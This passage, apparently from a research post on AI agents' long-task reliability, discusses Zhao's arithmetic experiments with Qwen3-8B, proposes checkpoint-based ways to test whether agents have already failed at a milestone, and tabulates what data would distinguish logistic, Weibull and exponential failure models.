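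When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate fell to about the level of a fresh 24-step task. A manager splitting a task would need to supply a correct intermediate result to get the same benefit.

### From arithmetic to agents' work

These experiments show that a long task can be harder from the start, but not how often this happens in software engineering. Zhao tested two fairly small open models on one kind of puzzle. The models had no tools or files and couldn't run code and see an error message. There is also no obvious way to convert 48 steps of arithmetic into hours of human work.

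A realistic version would use a programming task of about three hours with a natural milestone after one hour. Half of the runs would get the full assignment, and the other half would get only the part up to the milestone. Hidden tests would check the first hour's work in both. Some of the full-assignment runs should use the same codebase as the shorter runs, and others a larger one, to show whether the amount of reading matters as it did in the arithmetic.

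It would be harder to tell whether an agent can still succeed than to check a partial result in arithmetic. An agent with a longer assignment may sensibly work in a different order and have nothing ready to test at the milestone. Requiring a fixed order, or showing the agent its test results, would change the task. Agents also recover from some of their mistakes, so one that fails a test at one hour may still complete the task.

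To test whether an agent had already failed by a milestone, researchers can copy its work at that point and let several fresh runs continue from the copy. If these runs almost never finish the task, while runs from a correct milestone often do, the agent had probably already failed. This takes more computing time, but no extra expert hours to measure how long people take.

Benchmark designers may not need to run every task at two lengths. Zhao randomly split the 100 tasks of two experiments 200 times, using half at each length each time. The gap remained statistically significant in every split of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of the other. Designers whose benchmarks already repeat runs could therefore learn a lot by recording checkpoints, as long as the short and long tasks have comparable openings.

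The table shows what each kind of data could settle. The costs are for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, and the sample sizes apply if the tasks are sound and independent.

| Data | Accounts it separates | Main cost | Result that would favour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 one-minute tasks, with the slope already known | Logistic and Weibull on easy work | Checking every task for faults; about 10 expert hours of timing | About 2 failures: logistic. About 7: Weibull |
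| 175 tasks of 160 hours | Logistic and Weibull on long work | At least 28,000 expert hours | About 22 successes: logistic. About 11: Weibull |
| 25 tasks of 160 hours | Exponential and the other two curves | At least 4,000 expert hours | No success: exponential. One or more: logistic or Weibull |
| Repeated attempts at the same tasks | Falling, constant and rising hazards, if long tasks start like short ones | Computing time | Two successes are as hard as one on a task more than twice as long: falling. Twice as long: constant. Less than twice: rising |
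| Checkpoints halfway through tasks of one length, with repeated attempts | Falling, constant and rising hazards at that length | Milestones that evaluators can score | Finishing is likelier than passing the first half twice: falling. Equally likely: constant. Less likely: rising |
| The same tasks at two lengths, with a shared checkpoint | A hazard that rises during the work and a long task that is harder from the start | Building matched versions; no timing of people | Equal success on the shared part: rising hazard. Lower success in the long version: harder start |
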